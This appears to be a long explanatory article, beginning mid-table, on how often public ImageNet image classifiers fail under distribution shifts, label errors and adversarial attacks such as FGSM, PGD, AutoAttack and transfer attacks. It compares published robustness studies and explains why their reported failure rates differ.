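| ImageNet validation images | 71.4 | 75.9 | 86.6 |
| The same images with revised labels (ImageNet-Real) | 78.8 | 82.6 | 89.7 |
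| New photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 58.6 | 63.3 | 77.1 |
| Random backgrounds and angles (ObjectNet) | 12.5 | 17.9 | 30.6 |
| Art, cartoons and other styles (ImageNet-R) | 27.0 | 35.4 | 64.2 |
| Black-and-white sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 16.9 | 23.0 | 49.9 |
| Artificially restyled pictures (Stylized-ImageNet) | 3.0 | 7.4 | 24.9 |
| Difficult viewpoints (ImageNet-V) | 10.1 | 12.5 | 27.3 |
| Photographs chosen for difficulty (ImageNet-A) | 2.8 | 0.1 | 59.8 |

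ImageNet-V2 is the mildest of these changes. Its makers collected new photographs to match the original test, and Liu and colleagues group it with the ordinary validation images, not the distribution shifts. ResNet-50's error rate still rises from 24% to 37% on it, and every model in the study that wasn't specially trained to resist attacks loses 9 to 15 points of accuracy. A user who downloads a classifier because of its ImageNet accuracy should therefore expect it to do noticeably worse on new pictures, even ordinary-looking ones.

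Results from ARES-Bench suggest that much of the drop occurs because the new pictures are harder. Researchers may also have spent so long improving their scores on the old pictures that those scores now overstate how well the models perform. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, warn about this, arguing that repeatedly ranking models on a fixed test set favours those that happen to fit it. If this were the main cause, recent models should lose the most, because their designers had more years to tune them to the same images, but in ARES-Bench they tend to lose the least.

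ImageNet-V2 is also fairly small. Liu and colleagues use one of its three versions, which has 10,000 photographs, so chance alone could move a model's score by about a point in either direction. ConvNeXt-L's score of 77.1% is therefore not meaningfully different from the 77.0% scored by Swin-L, another large network.

Some errors come from the labels. ImageNet-Real uses the original pictures but accepts several labels when a picture shows more than one thing, so a model can get credit for naming the desk in a picture labelled "computer keyboard". With the revised labels, ResNet-50's error rate falls from 24% to 17%. Error rates on other sets with a single label per picture, including ImageNet-V2, may be too high for the same reason.

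Accuracy falls much further on ObjectNet. ResNet-50 labels only 17.9% of its photographs correctly, ConvNeXt-L 30.6%, and Swin-L, the best in the study, 31.6%. ObjectNet's scenes were deliberately randomised, so it contains far more strange views than an ordinary photo album. These low scores matter more for a household robot, which may find a chair lying on its side, than for a shop that photographs every product from the front.

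Backgrounds alone probably do not explain the low scores. Hesse and colleagues used pictures of objects cut out and pasted onto new backgrounds, which came either from another picture of the same category or from a random category. Both sets have flaws from cutting and pasting, so comparing them removes the effect of those flaws. Accuracy was lower on the random backgrounds by about 20 points for AlexNet, 7 for ResNet-50 and 3 for the base size of EVA-02, a recent transformer network. The pictures differ from those in ObjectNet, so the losses are not directly comparable, but 7 points is a small part of ResNet-50's 58-point fall on ObjectNet. Unusual angles and rotations seem to matter more. Liu and colleagues similarly describe changes of viewpoint as one of the main weaknesses of current models.

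Results on artificially corrupted images may be a poor guide to performance on new photographs. In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to artificial changes did little to predict robustness to natural ones, after accounting for each model's accuracy on unaltered images. Hesse and colleagues, by contrast, found a strong link between robustness to corruptions and robustness to unfamiliar pictures, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean both measures ranked the models identically).

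These results may be compatible. The unfamiliar pictures in the later study are mostly drawings, outlines and stylised images, not new photographs. The models with suspiciously low corruption scores also tend to do badly on those pictures, which would strengthen the correlation even if a testing fault were the cause. Someone who plans to classify photographs from a new camera or country would learn more from testing a model on a few hundred of those photographs than from a high ImageNet-C score.

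### Drawings and other styles

ResNet-50 correctly labels 35.4% of the art and cartoons in ImageNet-R and 23.0% of the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch. One reason is that it relies heavily on texture. Researchers can measure this with composite pictures, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Hesse and colleagues report that when ResNet-50's answer matches either the shape or the texture, it matches the shape only 22% of the time. A line drawing has the right shape but almost none of the right texture, so it contains little of the information ResNet-50 relies on most.

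The large SigLIP 2 model classifies images by shape 69% of the time. Across the 326 models, those that rely more on shape also tend to do better on unfamiliar kinds of images, with a rank correlation of 0.62. This doesn't prove that relying on shape makes them do better, because the models differ in many other ways, including their training images.

Hesse and colleagues calculate a model's relative robustness on five sets of unfamiliar pictures (ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, Stylized-ImageNet, a set of edge drawings and a set of silhouettes) and take the geometric mean of the results. ResNet-50 scores 0.50, while the large SigLIP 2 scores 1.06. Their average accuracies on these sets are about 38% and 87%.

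SigLIP 2's score above 1 is misleading as a comparison between strange and ordinary pictures, because the tasks differ. ImageNet-R, for instance, covers only 200 of the 1,000 categories and leaves out many of the fine distinctions that make the standard test hard. SigLIP 2 was also trained on a huge collection of web pictures, which must have included many drawings and cartoons, so these are probably not new to it, as they would be to a model trained only on ImageNet photographs. The size of the collection doesn't seem to be the only reason for its success, though. Hesse and colleagues found that vision-language models took 14 of the top 15 places for accuracy on these pictures, ahead of other models with similarly large training sets.

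The geometric mean can also hide where a model fails. A model that scores 0.6 on four of the sets and 0.001 on the fifth has a geometric mean of only 0.17, although its ordinary average is 0.48. Three versions of a network called EfficientNetV2 that were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k score between 0.13 and 0.16, whereas the versions without this pre-training score between 0.32 and 0.64. A near-total failure on one set, or a mistake in testing it, could explain the low scores. For a user who cares about sketches, the result on sketches is more useful than the combined figure.

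### Pictures chosen because a model fails on them

In ARES-Bench, ResNet-50 labels only 0.1% of ImageNet-A correctly, a failure rate of 99.9% on that set. This is its worst result in the benchmark, but also its least informative. ImageNet-A contains real, unaltered photographs that its creators chose because a ResNet-50 model got them wrong, so a very low score was expected.

Other results in the study show the effect of this selection. VGG-16 is worse than ResNet-50 on every other set in the table, but it gets 2.8% of ImageNet-A right. A self-supervised ResNet-50, which has the same layout but different weights, gets 4.0%, although it is slightly less accurate on ordinary images. The original ResNet-50's near-zero score is therefore specific to its weights. Similar networks also score low, presumably because they make many of the same mistakes.

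ImageNet-A is more useful for comparing newer models, since nobody chose its pictures to make those models fail. Swin-L labels 61.0% correctly and ConvNeXt-L 59.8%, so both correctly label most of the photographs that ResNet-50 could not. Their error rates of about 40% are a poor guide to how often they fail in everyday use, because the set contains no easy pictures.

ImageNet-V has a similar bias. Its 10,000 images show three-dimensional objects from viewpoints found with an attack method that searches for errors. An object on a table may never otherwise appear from such an angle. ResNet-50 classifies 12.5% of the images correctly and ConvNeXt-L 27.3%.

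Zhang and colleagues create new test pictures for each model. An image generator changes the style of a photograph in small steps, each of which makes the tested model less likely to give the right answer. After every step, three other large models vote on whether the picture still shows the original object. The process stops when a vote fails or after 50 steps, and the last picture that passed the vote goes into the test. Accuracy falls from 76.3% on the original photographs to 30.6% on the new pictures for ResNet-50, from 82.1% to 45.4% for a ConvNeXt model, and from 81.7% to 54.9% for a Swin model.

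This method avoids the unfairness of ImageNet-A because it tests every model on pictures designed to fool that model. The pictures therefore differ between models, and one model may get easier pictures than another if the generator is worse at fooling it. The three voting models can also mistakenly accept a picture that no longer shows a dog, in which case a correct answer from the tested model is counted as an error. The results give some reason to prefer the Swin model for pictures in unusual styles, but they do not mean it would mislabel 45% of the pictures a user happened to collect.

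## How often do public classifiers fail under deliberate attack?

Someone who has the weights of an ordinary public classifier can make it mislabel almost any picture. Under a strong standard attack that changes each pixel value by probably no more than 4/255, the average ImageNet model labels only about 3% of images correctly, down from about 80%. Weaker attacks and attackers without the weights succeed less often. Some of these lower success rates are close to the AI Risk Database's 40%, but they are percentages of images, while the 40% is a percentage of tests failed.

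### The attack as an optimisation problem

During training, a computer adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.1 when the model gives the correct label 90% and about 4.6 when it gives it 1%. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to increase the loss. Liu and colleagues write the problem like this:

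x_adv = the x′ that maximises L(x′, y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, y is its correct label, L is the loss, and ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the change. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, x′ can be any picture in which every pixel value differs from the original by at most 4 on the 0–255 scale.

Such small changes can do great damage because there are so many of them. Suppose a picture has 150,528 values, and moving any one of them by 1/255 changes the correct label's lead over the runner-up by only 0.00001. Moving every value by 4/255, up or down at random, typically changes the lead by about 0.016 because most of the effects cancel out. If an attacker instead chooses each direction to reduce the lead, the effects add up to about 6, or 388 times as much. A lead of 6 means that the model assigns the correct label about 400 times the runner-up's probability, so this attack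 could overturn a very confident answer. Real networks don't respond this evenly, but the same reasoning explains why camera noise does far less harm than an attack of the same size.

The correct label may still rank first after the loss rises. Testers therefore use the loss to guide the search, then check which label the model gives the altered picture.

### One step or many

The simplest of the common attacks is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It starts by calculating the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss would change if each pixel value rose slightly. The attack then raises every value with a positive gradient by the full budget and lowers every value with a negative one by the same amount:

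x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L)

This attack needs only one gradient calculation per picture, so it is fast enough to run on hundreds of models. But the gradient describes the loss only close to the original picture, so by the time every value has moved by 4/255, some of those changes may no longer increase the loss.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

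x₍ₜ₊₁₎ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

The step size is α, and Π is a projection that moves any value over the budget back to the nearest permitted value. If a red value starts at 120 and the budget is four levels, an update that would raise it to 125 is cut back to 124. Liu and colleagues use 100 steps of 1/255, starting from a random point within the budget. The random start helps when the gradient at the original picture is a poor guide.

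More steps usually make the attack stronger, but they don't guarantee that it finds the worst permitted picture. PGD can get stuck where every small step lowers the loss, even if another permitted picture has a much higher loss. A poor choice of step size can also make a fragile model look robust.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack reduces these problems by combining four attacks that need no manual tuning. Croce and colleagues use it as the standard test for the RobustBench leaderboard. They run the attacks in sequence, and each one tries only the pictures that have survived so far:

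1. A version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes and tries to raise the cross-entropy loss.
2. The same method with a different loss, based on the gaps between the model's scores.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong label.
4. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients at all.

An image counts as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds. Suppose a model labels 760 of 1,000 clean images correctly. The first attack breaks 720 of them, the second breaks 15 of the remaining 40, the third breaks three more and the fourth breaks none. The model's robust accuracy is then 22 out of 1,000, or 2.2%. A tester who stopped after the first attack would have reported 4%.

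The second loss is useful because cross-entropy depends on the scale of the network's scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the labels unchanged but pushes the top probability so close to 100% that the computer may round the gradient to zero. A gradient attack then has no direction to follow, even though the model is just as easy to fool as before. The second loss is a ratio of two gaps between scores, so rescaling doesn't affect it.

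### Attacks that use only a model's outputs

Square Attack needs the scores a model gives each label, but not the model's weights. It picks a random square in the picture and shifts the pixel values inside it as far as the test allows. If this shrinks the correct label's lead, it keeps the change, and otherwise it tries another square. The squares get smaller as the search continues. Square Attack doesn't calculate gradients, so it can expose models that seem robust only because their gradients are useless to an attacker.

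HopSkipJump needs even less information because it uses only the model's final label. It starts with a picture the model already labels wrongly, such as random noise, and blends it with the original until it finds the point where the label switches. It then tries many small random changes around that point to estimate which direction leads to wrong answers. It takes a step in that direction, blends the picture towards the original again, and repeats the process. The altered picture gradually looks more like the original while the label stays wrong.

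PGD searches for the most harmful change within a fixed budget, while HopSkipJump searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. A tester has to stop HopSkipJump after a set number of queries (requests for the model's answer) and check whether the change it found fits the budget.

Black-box attacks that use only the model's predicted labels and aim for one particular wrong answer often need 5,000 to 50,000 queries, according to *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites recent attacks that succeeded 36% to 48% of the time on ImageNet with 5,000 queries. Causing any error at all is easier, because 999 of the 1,000 labels would count as a success. A model that withstands thousands of queries may still fail after ten steps of PGD.

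### Results for ordinary public models

Hesse and colleagues attacked all 326 public models in their study with FGSM and ten-step PGD, using a budget of 8/255, twice the usual one for ImageNet. They reported the geometric mean of each model's relative robustness to the two attacks. ResNet-50 scored 0.03 and ViT-B/16 scored 0.18.

The geometric mean of two numbers is never less than the smaller one, so under the more damaging attack the model kept a share of its clean accuracy no larger than the mean. For ResNet-50, the mean is 0.03 and clean accuracy is 0.76, so the model labeled at most about 2% of all images correctly under that attack (0.03 × 0.76) and mislabeled about 98% or more. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for other models.

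| Model | Clean accuracy | Relative robustness | Minimum share mislabelled under the more damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.57 | 0.04 | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 98% |
| CLIP, large, trained on LAION-2B | 0.75 | 0.01 | 99% |
| SigLIP 2, base size | 0.78 | 0.12 | 91% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 85% |
| EVA-02, base size | 0.88 | 0.21 | 82% |
| ConvNeXt V2, base size, pre-trained | 0.87 | 0.28 | 76% |
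| CLIP, large, OpenAI's version | 0.76 | 0.32 | 76% |
| SigLIP 2, large | 0.82 | 0.32 | 74% |

All of these models fail on most images, but some fail more often than others. The two CLIP models have the same basic design and nearly the same clean accuracy, yet under attack one keeps about a third of its accuracy and the other almost none. They were trained on different collections of web images, which may explain part of the gap. A result for "CLIP" may therefore not apply to the particular CLIP model a user plans to download.

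The PGD formula printed in the study leaves out the projection step. Without projection, ten steps of 8/255 could change a value by as much as 80/255, which would make the test much harsher. The step is probably missing only from the text, because the study's attack-resistant models keep about half of their accuracy on average, which would be very surprising if the changes were ten times the stated budget.

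Some of the high scores also look doubtful. A ResNet-50 trained with the A1 recipe scores 0.55 under attack, while an adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the same study scores only 0.36. The A1 model also scores implausibly low on corrupted images, as does the 4gf version of RegNet-Y. That version scores 0.17 under attack, while two smaller versions and a much larger one score 0.05 or less. The testing fault suspected in the corrupted-image results could also have made the attacks less effective.

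Hesse and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, which removed most of the apparent differences. Nearly all the models without adversarial training fell below 10% accuracy. Average relative robustness in the collection dropped from 0.2 to 0.04, which means AutoAttack succeeded on about 96% of the images that the models had originally labelled correctly. Since average clean accuracy is about 80%, the models on average labelled about 3% of all images correctly under attack.

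The budget for this test was probably 4/255. Two of the adversarially trained models came from Liu and colleagues, who had tested them with AutoAttack at that budget. Each model's relative robustness differs by at most 0.01 between the two studies, which would be unlikely if the budgets were different.

None of the main groups of ordinary models did well. A dozen standard networks, mostly ResNets and DenseNets, averaged 0.03 in relative robustness, and 24 vision-language models averaged 0.01. Sixteen transformers trained only on ImageNet-1k averaged 0.09, one of the better results, but they still mislabelled about 93% of all images. Hesse and colleagues used FGSM and PGD for their main ranking because AutoAttack succeeded too often for their purposes. That choice is sensible for comparing models, but it makes the main scores too optimistic for anyone who expects a capable attacker.

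### Robustness curves

A robustness curve shows a model's accuracy at every budget, from no change up to some maximum. To draw one, Liu and colleagues search for the smallest budget at which an attack makes the model mislabel each image. They use a binary search, which halves the range at every step. If an attack succeeds at 4/255, for example, the next might use 2/255, and if that fails, the one after might use 3/255. For images the model mislabels without any attack, the smallest budget is zero. The failure rate at any budget is the share of images whose smallest budget is no larger.

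A model's true accuracy under attack cannot rise as the budget grows, because every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 4/255. If a published accuracy curve rises, the attack has missed errors at the larger budget.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) give enough numbers in *Defense That Attacks* to trace one model's curve. Their ResNet-50 is adversarially trained with a budget of 2/255, so it should resist small changes much better than the ordinary version. They attacked it with 20 steps of PGD on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

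| Budget | Labelled correctly | Mislabelled | Approximate attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 39.4% | – |
| 1/255 | 45.3% | 54.7% | 25% |
| 2/255 | 31.5% | 68.5% | 48% |
| 4/255 | 13.2% | 86.8% | 78% |

The same attack on the same model can therefore have a success rate of 25% or 78%, depending on the budget. A rate of 40%, like the headline figure from the AI Risk Database, would correspond to a budget between 1/255 and 2/255. Accuracy falls fastest at the start. The first 1/255 lowers it by about 15 points, while going from 4/255 to 5/255 lowers it by only five, since few correct answers are left to lose.

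An ordinary ResNet-50 starts with higher accuracy, 76%, but loses it much faster. Under the more damaging of Hesse and colleagues' attacks at 8/255, its accuracy is at most about 2%. Similar networks already average about 2% under AutoAttack at what was probably half that budget, so most of the drop must happen before 4/255.

Liu and colleagues used AutoAttack on 1,000 randomly chosen images to plot how the accuracy of ordinary models fell as the allowed change to each image grew. Some of the more accurate models, including Swin-B and XCiT-L, lost accuracy faster than others. The ViT networks were the most robust to larger changes, and the most robust ordinary model was a large ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. Network size made little difference within a family, and the curves lay close together because all the models were so easy to fool.

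Curves can also settle disagreements that come from testing at a single budget. Liu and colleagues describe two studies from 2021. One found transformers more robust than convolutional networks, and the other found no advantage. They attribute the conflict to the studies' different budgets. If one model starts with higher accuracy and another loses accuracy more slowly, their curves can cross, and a tester could make either model look more robust by choosing the budget. The ranking matters less for ordinary classifiers at 4/255, because a user gains little from choosing a model that mislabels 93% of images over one that mislabels 97%.

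### Attacks made on a different model

An adversarial example made on one classifier, the surrogate, often fools others too. This is called transfer, and it matters most when an attacker doesn't know which model someone is using or can't get its weights.

Attacks transfer partly because different networks learn to rely on similar patterns. But an attack can also exploit quirks that only the surrogate has, and the resulting changes to the picture don't help fool the target. Attacks designed for transfer are meant to depend less on the details of a single network, for example by resizing the picture at random between steps or combining the current gradient with earlier ones.

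Liu and colleagues compared five such methods at a budget of 8/255, testing images made on each ordinary model against the others. The attacks transferred better between models with similar designs than between convolutional networks and transformers. The ViT networks were the hardest to fool, as in the white-box tests. ConvNeXt models were the best surrogates, possibly because their design combines features of both families.

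Awad and colleagues studied whether adversarial training changes how well a model serves as a surrogate. They used four small networks, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, to make altered copies of 2,000 ImageNet images, then tested eight larger networks, also in both versions, on those copies. The ordinary weights came from TensorFlow's public collection. The attack, MIG, adds up gradients calculated on copies of the image that range from nearly black to full brightness. Its perturbation budget was 16/255, four times the usual one, so many of the changes may have been visible.

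The table gives the average accuracy of the target models.

| Images shown to the targets | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Made on ordinary surrogates | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Made on adversarially trained surrogates | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Images made on adversarially trained surrogates were more effective than those made on ordinary surrogates, by about six points against ordinary models and 35 points against adversarially trained ones. A defence that makes one model harder to attack directly can therefore make it a better tool for attacking others. The extra risk for someone using an ordinary public classifier looks modest, though, because images from ordinary surrogates already reduced accuracy by more than half.

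In 27 of the 32 pairings of a surrogate design with an ordinary target, images made on the adversarially trained version of the surrogate reduced the target's accuracy more than images made on the ordinary version. Most of the exceptions involved closely related networks. For instance, images made on an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced the accuracy of DenseNet-201 to 8.5%, compared with 12.0% for images from the adversarially trained version.

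When an attacker chooses a surrogate model, the choice of network can matter more than the training method. Attack images made with an ordinarily trained EfficientNet-B0 reduced the accuracy of ordinarily trained targets to 22.8% on average, while those made with an adversarially trained ViT-Tiny reduced it only to 34.9%.

Failure rates varied just as much between targets. With the same attack and budget, ordinary targets mislabelled between 40% (EfficientNetV2-L) and 95% (MobileNetV3-Large) of the images made with ordinary surrogates. A low failure rate in a transfer test may therefore only mean that the tester chose an unsuitable surrogate. Testing the target with several surrogates and using its worst result would be fairer.

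Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely on features that many models share. They compared maps of the pixels that most influenced two versions of DenseNet-121. In a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied more on feather texture and background. Changing an ostrich's defining features should affect many classifiers, while changing a patch of texture might affect only a few. This is plausible, but a few example pictures can't rule out other explanations.

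In an earlier study with a conflicting result, Croce and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred poorly from attack-resistant models to ordinary ones but well in the other three combinations. The results may differ because the two studies used very different models and images. Croce and colleagues worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel pictures in ten categories, and with models trained to resist changes of 8/255. Awad and colleagues trained their models against changes of only 2/255 and then attacked with changes of up to 16/255. Models trained against small changes may make good surrogates while those trained against larger changes do not, but neither group tested this directly.

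An attacker may not need a surrogate trained for the same task. Xu and colleagues designed a single pattern that could be added to many different images to make classifiers give them all the same chosen label. They used one public CLIP model and unrelated public pictures, but not the target models or their training data. Their success rate on ordinary ImageNet classifiers reached 85.1%.

That is their best result on ImageNet, not an average, so it shouldn't be taken as the expected failure rate for a downloaded model. However, the attack counts as successful only if the classifier gives the label the attacker chose. If the model mislabels a cat as some other object, the attack has failed, so the total share of mislabelled images could be higher.

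## Why does the same model get such different failure rates?

An ordinary public classifier could fail 40% of the AI Risk Database's attacks and still mislabel 97% of images in an academic test. The 40% is the share of tests failed, some of which may have used weak attacks, small budgets or lenient pass marks. Academic studies report the share of images mislabeled, and the strictest count an image as a failure if any one of several strong attacks works. Labels, image samples and attack code also affect the results, but usually less.

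### How one model can score both 40% and 95%

Suppose a tester runs ten attacks on a classifier that labels every clean image correctly. Four of the attacks each make it mislabel 95% of the images, and the other six each make it mislabel 15%. If the pass mark is an error rate below 20%, the model fails four of the ten tests, so its test failure rate is 40%. Its average error rate over the ten attacks is 47%. If an image counts as a failure when any attack on it succeeds, the failure rate is at least 95%. A stricter pass mark of 10% would raise the test failure rate to 100% without changing any of the model's answers.

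AutoAttack counts a model as failing on an image if any one of its attacks succeeds. Croce and colleagues note that an earlier benchmark drew criticism for averaging over attacks instead. An attacker needs only one method that works, so an average understates the danger from anyone who can try several.

Robust Intelligence has not published its pass marks or budgets, so nobody outside the company can say how much each cause contributed to its 40% figure. Awad and colleagues' results suggest that the budget alone could have a large effect.

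A low query limit could matter as much. AutoAttack's version of Square Attack, one of the company's example attacks, may use up to 5,000 queries per image, according to a copy of the documentation on Ecosyste.ms. On 200 images, the default sample in the company's commercial software, that could mean a million runs of each model, or a billion runs for 1,000 models. A limit of 100 queries would cut the total to 20 million. Anyone screening a large collection therefore has good reason to set a low limit, but doing so also makes the models look more robust.

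The choice of models probably explains less of the gap. In the study by Hesse and colleagues, the main groups of ordinary ImageNet models kept on average between 0% and 9% of their clean accuracy under AutoAttack. The database also covered classifiers for other tasks, some of which may be harder to fool. But this could be the main explanation only if about half of the database's classifiers were far more robust than almost any ordinary ImageNet model.

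### The reported rates

The table gives some of the main results with their conditions.

| Source | Models and test | Budget | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Half of classifiers, simple transformations | – | Tests failed | 38% |
| Robust Intelligence | Half of classifiers, adversarial attacks | Unpublished | Tests failed | 40% |
| Liu and colleagues | ResNet-50, clean images, original labels | – | Images mislabelled | 24% |
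| Liu and colleagues | ResNet-50, clean images, revised labels | – | Images mislabelled | 17% |
| Hesse and colleagues | ResNet-50, corrupted images | – | Images mislabelled | 61% |
| Hesse and colleagues | ResNet-50, worse of FGSM and PGD | 8/255 | Images mislabelled | About 98% or more |
| Hesse and colleagues | Average model, AutoAttack | Probably 4/255 | Images mislabelled | 97% |
| Awad and colleagues | Adversarially trained ResNet-50, PGD | 1/255 | Attack success rate | 25% |
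| Awad and colleagues | Adversarially trained ResNet-50, PGD | 4/255 | Attack success rate | 78% |
| Awad and colleagues | Ordinary models, images made on other models | 16/255 | Images mislabelled | 40% to 95% |

Very few pairs of rows differ in only one condition. The two PGD results differ only in budget, so the budget explains the whole difference between them. The 40% in the last row is a share of images, so its match with the database's figure is a coincidence.

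### A weak test that flattered the A1 models

The A1, A2 and A3 training recipes provide the clearest example of a misleadingly good result. Hesse and colleagues compared 19 ordinarily trained networks with versions trained by each recipe. Under FGSM and ten-step PGD, the ordinary versions had an average relative robustness of 0.12 and the A1 versions 0.47, so the A1 models looked about four times as robust. Under AutoAttack, the averages were 0.03 and 0.05. That difference was statistically significant, but it amounts to only about two more correctly classified images in every hundred.

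A weak FGSM attack could explain only part of the 0.47, which is the geometric mean of the FGSM and PGD results. An attack is unlikely to make a model more accurate than it was on clean images, so relative robustness under FGSM should be at most 1. Relative robustness under PGD would then have to be at least 0.22 (0.47 squared). PGD therefore left the A1 models with at least four times as many correct answers as AutoAttack did.

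AutoAttack reduced the A1 models' score to 0.05, probably with half the perturbation budget (4/255 instead of 8/255). At 8/255, they would presumably have scored even lower. The scores of the study's 11 adversarially trained models are further evidence that the budgets differed. These models averaged 0.52 under FGSM and PGD and 0.68 under AutoAttack, which would be very odd at equal budgets because AutoAttack includes two improved versions of PGD.

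FGSM and PGD probably missed errors that AutoAttack could find. Hesse and colleagues suggest instead that the recipes make models more robust by increasing the distance between the training images and the decision boundaries, where a model's label changes. If this explained most of the gain, AutoAttack should also have had difficulty finding errors, especially with a smaller budget. Long training doesn't fully explain the gain either, because A3 makes only 100 passes through the training images, compared with 600 for A1, and its models still scored 0.32 under the weaker attacks.

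### How gradients can mislead an attack

A model can give FGSM and PGD a useless gradient and still be easy to fool.

Rounding is the simplest case. Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of eight. Both 122 and 122.1 become 120, so a tiny change doesn't affect the loss and the gradient is zero. FGSM then leaves the picture unchanged. But raising the value from 122 to 126, within a budget of 4/255, changes the rounded value from 120 to 128. Square Attack can find this change because it needs no gradient. The rounding doubles the size of the change, so the model could be more fragile than one without rounding.

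Gradients can also point the wrong way. Suppose raising a pixel value by four levels would increase the loss, but the loss dips slightly over the first half level. The gradient at the original picture reflects only the dip, so FGSM lowers the value by the full budget when it should raise it. If this happened for half the pixel values, the changes that raise the loss and those that lower it would mostly cancel, and the attack might do little more damage than camera noise. PGD's smaller steps help, but it can still fail if there are many such dips.

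The A1 models are not known to round their inputs, so more plausible causes are dips in the loss or the problem with very large scores that AutoAttack's second loss avoids. Results from each of AutoAttack's four attacks would help distinguish these explanations, but Hesse and colleagues report only the combined result. If most of the extra errors came from the second loss, the scale of the scores would be the likely cause. If they came from Square Attack, that would suggest a problem with the gradients. A fault in the testing code is also possible, given the same models' implausible scores on corrupted images. Whatever the cause, a score of 0.47 is no reason to expect an A1 model to withstand a capable attacker.

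Croce and colleagues describe a model with stronger evidence of misleading gradients. Its creators reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%. Square Attack accounted for more than ten points of that drop, after the gradient-based attacks had finished. This is a warning sign because an attack that uses the model's weights should normally do better than one that uses only its output scores. When the team ran Square Attack again from 30 random starting points, accuracy fell to 7.4%. The model's failure rate was therefore 48% in its creators' test, 82% under AutoAttack and 93% after the repeated Square Attack runs.

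AutoAttack now warns the tester whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points further than the gradient-based attacks do. RobustBench excludes models that have zero gradients, give random answers or solve an optimisation problem for each picture, because standard attacks often overestimate their robustness. Someone who tests a model from an ordinary model hub has to check for these problems themselves.

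### Differences in attack code

Two testers can use different code for what they report as the same attack. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that public libraries often contain rewritten attacks that nobody has checked against the original code, and that some have bugs or perform worse without visible signs. They add that studies don't consistently allow each attack the same amount of computing. A faulty attack usually finds fewer errors, so these problems tend to make models look more robust than they are.

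Results can even disagree within a single study. Liu and colleagues give two FGSM results for what appears to be the same adversarially trained Swin-B. Its accuracy under attack is 63.2% in their comparison of network designs and 73.4% in their comparison of training methods, so its failure rate is about 37% or 27%. The clean accuracy and the PGD and AutoAttack results are identical both times, so the model is almost certainly the same. Their ViT-B shows a similar gap, with accuracies of 55.9% and 69.2%. The team may have used different FGSM settings or copied the wrong numbers.

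Another of their results looks wrong because a supposedly stronger attack did less damage. An adversarially trained XCiT-L kept 55.7% accuracy after one step of FGSM but 57.1% after 100 steps of PGD. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 49.6%, so both simpler attacks had missed some of the model's errors.

Randomness in the attack has much less effect. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack four times on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, with different random choices each time, and the model's robust accuracy of 25.31% varied by only about 0.01 percentage points. Using a different version of the software that prepares the images changed clean accuracy by up to 0.16 points. The choice of images can matter more. One of Liu and colleagues' models correctly labels 65.4% of the full validation set but 67.0% of the 1,000 images they used for attacks.

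### Wrong labels and minor mistakes

Even without an attack, ResNet-50's failure rate depends on which answers count as correct. The revised ImageNet labels raise its accuracy from 75.9% to 82.6%, which removes more than a quarter of its errors.

But the two figures probably cover different sets of images. Peychev, Müller and colleagues report in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* that the makers of the revised labels discarded 3,163 images on which the labellers disagreed. If the 82.6% covers only the remaining 46,837, ResNet-50 got about 38,700 of them right. Its accuracy on all 50,000 would then be 77.4% if every discarded image counted as an error and 83.7% if every one counted as correct. At least part of the improvement therefore comes from the new labels rather than from dropping difficult images.

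It is hard to say how many of the original labels are wrong. ImageNet's creators checked a sample by hand and found an error rate of 0.3%. Peychev and colleagues cite a later study that puts the rate in the validation set above 5.8%. The two checks used different images and probably different standards. A label can name something in a picture without naming its main subject.

Peychev and colleagues wrote software that sorts a model's errors by severity, and used it on 962 models. It first removes answers that are arguably correct. For example, ImageNet has separate categories for "tusker" (any animal with tusks) and "African elephant". The software accepts "tusker" for a picture labelled "African elephant", but not the reverse, since a tusker could be a boar. It also accepts the name of any other labelled object in the picture, such as the barn behind an ox. Missing labels of this kind explain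 up to 60% of a model's apparent errors.

The software treats the remaining errors as follows:

- It counts confusion between similar categories, such as a French horn and a cornet, as minor. The team sorted most of the 1,000 categories into 161 groups that an untrained person might mix up.
- It also counts an answer as minor if the picture shows something outside ImageNet's list and the model picks a close relative. One picture of butterflyfish has the label "coral reef", and the model's answer was "rock beauty", another fish.
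- It counts an error as explainable if the object is a very unusual example of its kind, or if the model names something that often appears alongside the object but isn't in the picture.
- It counts anything left over as a severe failure.

If an error fits several of these descriptions, the software assigns the least severe one, so it tends to undercount severe failures. The team also used its own judgement to group similar categories, and others might disagree with those groupings. For example, a collector of brass instruments might consider the French horn error serious.

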